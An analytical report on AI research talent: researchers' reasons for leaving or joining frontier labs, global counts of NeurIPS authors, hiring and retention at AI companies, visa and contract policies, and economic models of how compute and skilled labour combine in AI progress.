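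The best-known resignations therefore involved either people who went on to build AI elsewhere or people who weren't builders. Hinton comes closest to being a leading technical figure who simply stopped, but he was 75 and had never directed the training of a frontier language model. Many more capable people may have chosen not to build advanced AI without saying so publicly, such as students who became climate scientists instead of joining OpenAI.

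### "If I don't, someone worse will"

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which came out in later litigation between the two men, contains the most influential argument for building something one fears. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

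1. Someone will build advanced AI at about the same time whether or not I help.
2. If I stay out, less careful people will build it.
3. If I take part, my greater care will improve the result.
4. My taking part won't create more danger than my care removes.

Half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought AGI inevitable, so many researchers accept something like the claim that it will be built anyway. But even if AGI is inevitable, it could be delayed, and a delay of five years could matter a great deal for safety. The claim is also more plausible for an ordinary contributor than for one of a few hundred leads, who may be much harder to replace.

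The belief can also be self-fulfilling. If four companies each build only because they expect the other three to, each is right about the others, but only because they all reason the same way. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. "Pacing the Frontier" accepts that one company can't escape this alone, and calls for an agreement so that no company has to try.

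The history of AI companies gives reason to doubt the claim that others would be less careful. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and several of OpenAI's senior staff then left to found Anthropic. Musk started xAI as an alternative to OpenAI in 2023, and Sutskever later started Safe Superintelligence. These companies can't all have been the most careful, and each new one gave the rest another competitor. An employee who makes the claim is comparing themselves with their replacement. If a pretraining engineer leaves Google, the replacement will have the same managers and follow the same safety rules. An executive or a safety researcher has much more influence over how much care a company takes.

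There is some evidence that careful people can improve the result. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within nine months. The other two companies might have done so without Anthropic's example, since governments were asking for such policies.

Other evidence suggests that competition weakens good intentions. Leike had one of the most senior safety jobs in the industry and still felt he was losing. Hadfield wrote beneath the July statement that the pace of AI pressures companies to cut corners on safety. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition pushed all the companies to do as little as possible about catastrophic risks.

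A simple calculation shows how easily the added danger could cancel the benefit. Suppose that the chance of disaster is 20 percent if a careless company leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. A new careful company raises the chance that a careful one leads by 10 percentage points. It therefore lowers the total risk by one percentage point:

0.10 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.01

If the new company also makes its rivals hurry, and this adds more than one percentage point to the risk, the founders have increased the risk overall. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a founder who makes this argument needs some estimate of both effects, and people usually talk only about the reduction in risk.

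The most serious objection is that the argument can justify building almost anything. If a rival's system had a 51 percent chance of causing a disaster, someone who accepted all four premises should build one with a 50 percent chance. A defender can answer that 50 percent is better than 51, and that refusing out of disgust would only make a disaster more likely. This answer is fair if the rival will go ahead whatever happens, but it fails if the rival is going ahead for the same reason, because the two could then try to stop together.

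The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a close parallel in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, could get a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse. He argued that people are especially responsible for what they do themselves, and shouldn't have to give up their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful. People who judge actions only by their results would reply that George's refusal keeps his conscience clear but leaves other people worse off.

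Even judged only on results, the argument is weak for someone whose main contribution is to make training faster, though it is fairly strong for someone who can change a company's safety decisions and who also pushes for an agreement that would let everyone slow down.

### Are the people closest to the work keener to build it?

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 9 percent of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in another survey. Respondents who worked in companies were also more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much. These results suggest that people closer to AI are more comfortable with it, at least in the wider field. O'Donovan and colleagues, however, think their results fit the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people nearest to a technology are less sure about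 it than those further away.

Frontier researchers are more confident about the technology but also seem more afraid of it. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, most of them saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Eagerness and fear often go together, perhaps because both are likely to be stronger in people who think AGI is near.

Part of the difference comes from who joins. Interview participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies. Beliefs may also affect which company people join. Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely as Google's to sign the July statement, perhaps because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, though its chief executive's signature must also have encouraged them to sign.

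Experience also changes people's minds. One former frontier researcher said that people inside the companies had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong every couple of years. Stephanie Chan of Google, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote beneath the statement that progress kept surprising her no matter how often she revised her forecasts. Experience seems to have made Geoff Penington of OpenAI less eager to go faster. According to thezvi, he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now he rather wishes they were harder.

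Part of the gap may come from what people feel free to say. One participant told Field and colleagues that academics look like cranks if they talk about runaway AI, whereas frontier employees hear their own leaders bring it up. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate what their technology will do, and that their employees may come to believe the exaggerations.

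Surveying the same people before they joined a frontier company and again a few years later would help separate these explanations. If recruits already differed from their classmates before joining, that would point to selection, while if their views changed mainly after they joined, that would point to persuasion. The survey would also have to follow those who left. The four former frontier researchers in the interviews had mixed views about how clear the path to automated research was, but four people are far too few to show whether their doubts caused them to leave or resulted from leaving.

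## Which companies and countries have the skilled people, and which want advanced AI without them?

More researchers who publish at AI's best-known conference now work in China than in the United States. But this count misses many people at frontier companies, the best known of which are American, because those companies now publish less. Several governments and rich companies have tried to hire or buy the people they lack, with mixed results.

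### Researchers who publish

For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2025. The conference accepted 5,823 papers, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of the 25,677 authors, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarises an essay by Ma. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the data came from OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories.

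Ma and Yang compared their results with a 2022 study by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. Both studies treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, work in China | 57% | 69% |
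| People of Chinese origin in the US for each person of US origin in China | 46 | 30 |

Only 13 percent of the 2025 group took their first degree in the United States, but 89 percent of those people work there. South Korea kept 77 percent of its graduates and Europe 60 percent.

These shares imply that nearly all of China's researchers took their first degree there, while about two thirds of those in the United States took theirs abroad. About 39 percent of the whole group studied in China and stayed (0.57 × 0.69), and 41 percent work there. The same calculation for the United States gives 12 percent who studied there and stayed, out of the 34 percent who work there.

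Ma and Yang also report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These sound like counts of people who moved that year, but they closely match the difference between the number who work in each country and the number who took their first degree there. For the United States, using the more exact share of 34.2 percent in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the sum is:

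(0.342 − 0.13) × 10,280 ≈ 2,180

The gain therefore seems to have built up over whole careers. Someone who moved to California in 2005 would count towards it.

The United States' share of authors can fall without researchers leaving the country. NeurIPS accepted about 2,700 papers in 2022, fewer than half as many as in 2025. If the ratio of authors to papers was the same in both years, the number of authors working in the United States rose from about 5,500 to 8,800, while the number in China more than tripled, from about 3,200 to 10,400.

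The two studies chose their samples differently. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors and a margin of error of 7 percent. The changes since then, of 12 to 14 percentage points, are probably too large to be due to chance. But Ma and Yang studied only the authors whose full histories they could trace, about 40 percent of the total. If researchers in China fill in their profiles more completely than others do, their study overstates China's share.

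China's rise in AI seems to owe more to people who never left than to those who came back. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions and published at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA. Ma and Yang think more graduates now stay in China because its AI industry offers plenty of jobs and American visas have become harder to get.

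### Researchers who don't

Google ranked first among institutions in the Carnegie sample in 2022. By 2025, Peking University was first, followed by Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST. Part of the reason may be that Google publishes less, since researchers drop out of the sample when their employer stops them from publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its internal review stricter and could hold back some sensitive papers on generative AI for six months (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

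Counting unpublished researchers could change the result. If the Carnegie shares hold for all 25,677 authors, China leads by about 1,600 people. The United States would draw level if its companies employed 1,600 more unpublished researchers of NeurIPS standard than Chinese companies do, which is quite possible. Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the job market, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at just ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of them do publish, though, and many might not get a paper into NeurIPS.

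Broader definitions put China much further ahead. The research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. China's total is higher than those of the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. MacroPolo noticed a similar pattern in citation-based studies, where China's share is larger when more papers and less-cited ones are included. The broadest counts are the least useful for judging where the leads are.

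The two countries' researchers overlap. The Economist found that 15 percent of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网.

### Who is gaining staff

Many of the press reports about which companies win and lose researchers draw on two datasets, one published by SignalFire in May 2025 and one from Zeki dated August 2026.

| Company | Hires per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Staff who stayed at least two years |
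|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported | 64% |

The first two columns of numbers come from Zeki, cited in Nolan, and the last comes from SignalFire, cited in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

Anthropic comes first in every column, but hires per departure is a misleading measure of loyalty because it mostly reflects growth. If two companies each start with 100 researchers and lose ten in a year, their researchers are equally likely to leave. But if one company only replaces the ten, its ratio is 1 to 1, while if the other doubles in size, it must hire 110 people and its ratio is 11 to 1.

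SignalFire's measure doesn't have that problem, but it covers only people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its 80 percent figure is probably based on little more than a hundred people. We can learn almost nothing from it about the thousands who have joined since.

SignalFire's eight-to-one ratio for moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is also getting old. SignalFire (2025) published it nine months before the February 2026 date given by IT168, a Chinese technology site. The firm's next report (SignalFire, 2026) has no new figures on moves between companies, but it does show how much effort goes into recruitment, with 9.2 percent of staff at six AI companies working in personnel or hiring.

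A third dataset comes from People in AI, which analyses LinkedIn profiles. 宁 reports its figures for the twelve months to August 2026. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent, nearly three quarters of them had joined within the year, and their median time at the company was 0.8 years. The researchers had 12 to 16 years of experience on average, so Anthropic was mostly hiring people who had gained their skills elsewhere.

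Those figures don't fit Zeki's very well. If 100 researchers became 250 and three quarters of the 250 were new, only about 62 of the original 100 remained. At Zeki's rate of 22 hires per departure, about 93 would have remained. People in AI finds researchers by searching for keywords in their profiles, so some of the missing people may only have changed job titles.

Google DeepMind still hires more people than it loses, but the ratio is much lower than in the second quarter of 2023, when it hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The number of specialists in language models and related systems at DeepMind almost certainly rose, though their share of the staff may have fallen. Zeki reports a net loss of these specialists because they made up 19.2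 percent of leavers and only 15.6 percent of joiners, but if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of them for every 19 it lost.

Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including cash from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet gone public. Some had joined to do open-ended science but ended up working on Google's products. Other researchers want more computing power or more say over what their company builds, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

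In China, about 30 of the nearly 70 technical people who left ByteDance's Seed division went to Tencent. Moonshot and DeepSeek have been much better at keeping their staff, according to a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews.

### Companies founded by people who left

In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found Discovery Loop. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that by December the company had a team of 43 and had raised $1.2 billion, partly from Google's parent company. It wants to build AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering, and it has run more than 5,000 automated attempts to improve its own models and infrastructure. Dean says his team is at least ten times as productive per person as others it has seen. He doesn't say how he measured this, and the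 announcement is also a recruitment advertisement.

The company has about $28 million for each member of its team, but that is little for developing frontier AI. Its entire $1.2 billion would have covered Anthropic's payroll for about nine weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argues that star founders lack large companies' computing power, data and ability to survive years of losses. It reports that training one frontier-sized model could soon cost close to a billion dollars.

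These companies also struggle to keep the people who made them attractive to investors. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. The fourth, Lilian Weng, said in July 2026 that the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025.

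Employees can have good financial reasons to leave a young company. Their shares may never be worth anything, whereas Google and Meta have let some researchers turn shares into cash within months, according to Fortune (2026). A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told the magazine that the departures there were about money more than anything else.

When leads at frontier AI companies leave to found their own, they often stop working on frontier models, which leaves fewer people who do. Anthropic is the main exception, but its founders left OpenAI in 2021, when training a leading model cost far less. Many later founders have chosen narrower aims. William Fedus, a former OpenAI researcher, leads a company that applies AI to science, and most of the ByteDance leaders who started businesses avoided general-purpose models.

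### Money without enough of the right people

Meta had plenty of AI researchers in 2025, but it wanted more people with recent experience with the most advanced AI. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, to hire its founder, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. Meta also offered researchers up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta soon had at least 16 recruits from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI.

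The new leaders took over an organisation that people inside Meta called "bloated", with teams competing for computing power. Within months Meta laid off many of its AI staff, which left just under 3,000 people in the superintelligence unit, according to R&D World. Several of the prized recruits also left quickly. Over the twelve months to August 2026, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, by People in AI's count. The 785 probably include people whom Meta chose to lay off, and the hiring drive may have left the company with about the same number of researchers but a much more experienced group at the top.

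Elon Musk's xAI, another well-funded latecomer, hired a strong founding team in 2023 but couldn't keep it. All his co-founders have left, and more than 50 researchers and engineers left after his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. Some of these researchers and engineers had lost their jobs, and Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them.

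Microsoft had the money and the computers, but it relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. In March 2024 it hired almost everyone at Inflection, a company that had trained its own large models. It reportedly paid Inflection $620 million for a licence to its technology and another $30 million for a promise not to sue. Seventeen months later, Microsoft's new group previewed its first large model trained entirely in-house. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI independently until October 2025, so the delay wasn't necessarily due to a lack of skill.

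Deals like this can be wasteful. Noam Shazeer stayed at Google for less than two years after its deal with Character.AI. What remained of Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney offered $20 million for part of it. 宁 counts at least six such deals in just over two years, worth over $40 billion in total.

The United Arab Emirates gained a good model through a partnership, but then lost several of the people who knew how to make the next one. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, worked with a small French company, LightOn, on a family of language models called Falcon. In 2023 one of them reached the top of Hugging Face's ranking of open models. Three of the people behind Falcon then founded a company, Adaptive ML, and a fourth, Guilherme Penedo, joined Hugging Face.

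The country also invested in a university, which later trained K2-Horizon. This gives it a more lasting source of skilled people, since students can learn on large training runs without leaving the country. The result is still some way behind the frontier, but few countries of about ten million people have come as close.

India has a different problem. It awards more AI-related bachelor's degrees than the United States, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, but no Indian institution was in Carnegie's top 30 in either 2022 or 2025. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave it access to about 4,000 advanced chips. Zeki lists Sarvam among the companies winning a growing share of research hires in Asia and the Pacific, so the programme may be helping to keep some people in the country.

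Armed forces find it even harder to hire skilled people, because they can't come close to matching the pay. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. As four part-time advisers, they couldn't train a model for the Army. A month later the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

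Buying access to advanced AI is much easier than building a team to develop it, but it leaves the buyer dependent on the seller, which can restrict how its models are used. A government that could train such models itself would not need a company's permission. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute because the company refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

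### Skill without the same ambition

Universities have many of the most skilled people but mostly don't try to build AGI. Peking, Tsinghua and KAIST lead the Carnegie ranking, but their researchers work on many separate problems. Swiss universities built Apertus to give the public an open model whose training anyone could inspect. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data and code behind its models for similar reasons.

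Some companies also have skilled people but do not aim to build advanced AI. Arthur Mensch, who worked at Google DeepMind before co-founding the French company Mistral, told the New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI and compared talk of it to religion. Mistral still trains large models, so his scepticism affects how it describes its work more than the work itself. Apple has lost more than 400 employees to OpenAI, according to Axios, and is suing OpenAI, claiming it used job interviews to extract secrets. Many of those employees may have been hardware engineers, so their departure is weak evidence about Apple's ability to train models.

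A few senior people in China have moved to employers with quite different goals. Wu Tian, a vice-president who had spent nearly two decades at Baidu, left in October 2026 to run AI research at Sany, which makes heavy machinery. ChinaTechNews reports that carmakers and drug companies are also bidding for such people, and that they care more about lowering factory costs than about scores on academic tests.

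### Visas, travel limits and contracts

The United States depends on foreign researchers but has made them harder to hire. Nearly half of those who earn AI-related doctorates there are not citizens, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. A 2020 presidential order bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers because of suspected links between their institutions and China's military. In September 2025 the government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers, and in 2026 it proposed a fee of $103,265.

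A frontier company can easily pay the fee, which is slightly less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a month. For a university or a small start-up, it could be more than a young researcher's annual salary. The fee is therefore likely to do the most harm by keeping out people at the start of their careers who might have become leads ten years later. Ma advises the United States to revoke the 2020 order.

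China is trying to attract foreigners with a special visa for scientists and generous grants, but has had little success so far, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

China also discourages some of its own people from leaving. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These restrictions may protect a few training methods, but they also make it harder for researchers to learn from colleagues abroad, and could discourage Chinese scientists in America from going home. The restrictions probably explain little of the rise in China's retention rate, because that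 rate covers thousands of academics and students.

Contracts can also delay people from joining a rival. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind has made some staff in Britain wait six to twelve months before doing so. Since rivals tend to catch up within months, much of what a researcher knows about a company's current methods could be out of date after a year's wait. Their judgement would still be valuable, but they would have spent a year away from large training runs.

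California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't use them to stop staff there from joining competitors. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because people who changed jobs spread know-how. China allows noncompete agreements for up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

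Companies can also retain staff by giving them shares that they forfeit if they leave, and Chinese AI and chip companies have started to give out more of these, according to Stan. But a rich enough rival can replace what a recruit would lose, as Meta did for some of its recruits in 2025.

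## Does the scarcity of skilled people slow AI progress?

Companies and governments compete for skilled people because they expect them to speed up progress. They are probably right, but doubling a frontier company's skilled staff without adding chips might speed up its research by only a fifth or a quarter. Losing most of the staff would slow research far more than doubling it would speed it up. How much more depends on how easily compute can replace people, which nobody has measured well.

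### What researchers said in 2022

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States what held back their work. It published the results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey in more detail. CSET listed about 31,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or had technical AI jobs in industry. Of these, 410 completed the survey and 123 answered part of it, together less than 2 percent of the list. Two thirds of those who finished were academics, and 120 people worked in industry.

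Respondents picked the project from the previous five years that they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, and 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. These answers are weak evidence of scarcity, because a project can depend on skills that are easy to find.

The question about budgets is more useful. If their budget doubled, 52 percent of respondents said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers or data than for lack of compute. But over the previous two years, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

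They answered differently when asked about the whole field. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, while 32 percent strongly agreed that more researchers had. Both answers may be right, since a professor with an idle server may need another student even if the field advances mainly by building bigger computers.

People who used a lot of compute were the main exception. They worried more about having enough in future, changed their plans more often for lack of it, and were more likely to put it first in their budgets. Heavy users at universities worried most. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggested that academics without much compute had already settled into subjects that don't need it, which would make them less likely to complain of a shortage.

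### Why frontier companies may be different

Few of the respondents can have trained anything close to a frontier model. When Gelles and colleagues asked about people's most compute-intensive project, the top answer was more than 500,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). So few people chose it that the team merged it with the next category down. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release, after which companies began to spend far more on chips and people.

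No similar survey covers frontier companies, so the newer evidence comes from comparing them. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that compute was the biggest factor in determining which companies could compete at the frontier, and that talented researchers probably couldn't make up for having a tenth as much compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Most of the best-known advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute, such as OpenAI and Google. But those companies also employed many of the best researchers, so we can't tell how much of their success came from compute.

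DeepSeek is the best evidence that skill can replace compute. Its V3 model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 with about an eleventh as many GPU-hours, on weaker chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* attributes much of this to better algorithms, including a design that uses only part of the model for each word. The comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Meta deliberately chose a simpler design and the figures leave out the experiments that came before each final run. DeepSeek's chief executive said his company's problem was the ban on exports of advanced chips to China, not money.

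### How much compute does a new idea need?

If researchers can find good ideas with little compute, a shortage of people who can find them should matter more. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated how powerful the researchers' hardware was and how many operations their experiments took.

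About half the innovations needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. H100s are the Nvidia chips that many companies were then using for training, and eight of them fit in one server, which many universities can afford. The team that invented the transformer in 2017 used one machine with eight older chips, which together had about 1 percent of the computing power of eight H100s.

Barnett concluded that a legal limit on compute alone probably wouldn't slow research dramatically. His results also suggest that for many important ideas, access to chips didn't set the successful researchers apart. Thousands of people, for example, could have used a machine like the one behind the transformer. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for its model, so its progress also depended on skilled people elsewhere who published their work.

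These estimates probably understate the role of compute. They leave out failed experiments, many later tests on larger models, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept secret. Some innovations also take little computation but a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, needed almost no training runs, but its inventors tested it on hardware as powerful as about 50 H100s. The hardware used to develop innovations has roughly doubled in power each year. If that continues, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

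In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much compute such innovations save by removing modern features from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. Most features saved less than half the compute on their own, and all of them together saved less than nine tenths. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, so small improvements couldn't explain most of the gain.

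The team traced most of it to two changes that save more compute as models get larger. One was the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM. A transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets implies a 352-fold saving. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7.

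Together these account for a factor of about 1,300, out of 3,360 for all the improvements the team considered. Because the savings multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms:

ln(1,300) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Changes that help mainly at large scale accounted for 88 percent of the estimated gain. However, the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 depends on a trend continuing far beyond what the team tested. The team also ran no experiments on better training data.

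The transformer appears in both studies, and its history helps to reconcile them. Eight people invented it with one machine, but most of its value appeared only when companies trained much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers who lack compute may discard such ideas. Good researchers are therefore more productive when they have more compute, and they also make better use of it. Scher, who discusses both studies, concludes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research is "not publicly established".

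### A formula for people and compute

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amount of each input. Several writers on AI research use this one:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is compute and L is skilled labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute, and r depends on how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

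It is easier to think about r through the elasticity of substitution, s. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent while the price of compute stays the same. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will then increase its compute per worker by about s percent. The two numbers are linked by:

r = (s − 1) / s

If s is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so a company with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. If s is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole project. At s = 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. At s = 1, r is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

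Take a = 0.5 and start with K = L = 1, so that output is also 1. If the company doubles its skilled labour but not its compute, output becomes:

- With s = 1: 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41
- With s = 0.5, so r = −1: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/2) ≈ 1.33

If it loses nine tenths of its skilled labour instead, output becomes:

- With s = 1: 0.1^0.5 ≈ 0.32
- With s = 0.5: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.18

| Skilled labour | Output if s = 0.5 | Output if s = 1 | Output if s = 2 |
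|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Ten times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |

The value of s matters little when a company doubles or halves its staff, but matters a lot for larger changes. With s = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double output, because they would all be waiting for the same chips.

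Losing people can delay research by far more time than adding people saves. Suppose a research programme takes one year. With s = 0.5, ten times as many people would finish it in about six and a half months, but a tenth as many would take five and a half years. With s = 1, the same changes would shorten it to just under four months or stretch it to a little over three years.

The formula treats all skilled labour as alike, which is a serious weakness here. A company that lost a tenth of its staff at random would fare much better than one that lost all its leads. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best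 one rather than a typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a shortage of exceptional people slows progress much more than the table suggests.

### Measuring how well compute replaces people

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure s for frontier AI research. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a lack of compute would hold back AI systems that do research, but s matters for human researchers too. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

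Their method follows from the definition of s. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so they looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used:

ln(K/L) = constant + s × ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave s = 2.58, which would make compute and people strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. As frontier models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to find out what works, so the same compute allows fewer useful experiments. Adjusting for the size of the companies' training runs lowered s to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

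The estimates differ so much because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. For example, if an operation costs a tenth of what it used to but training a frontier model takes a thousand times as many operations, a full-size experiment costs a hundred times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over the same period. If the relevant input is compute, they were switching to something that had become cheaper, as they would with a substitute, whereas if it is experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because people couldn't replace it.

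Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the version with experiments. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed enormously. However, the data for that version are worse, because the companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, so the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

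The assumption looks doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the actual ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but it probably hasn't.

The high estimate is also less robust than the low one. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, a value that would make compute and people slight complements. The low estimate stayed close to zero in most of their checks.

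Others have relied on analogy or judgment instead. According to Forethought, researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of s = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, even unlimited labour could then make research only about five times as fast. Forethought thinks this ceiling is implausibly low, because AI researchers with more time could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and make the software more efficient. It favours values of s between about 0.83 and 1 (r between −0.2 and 0), and at 0.83 unlimited labour could make research up to 32 times as fast.

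| Source | Estimate of s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, counting compute | 2.58 | Four AI companies, 2014 to 2024 |
| Whitfill and Wu, counting frontier experiments | −0.10 | The same companies |
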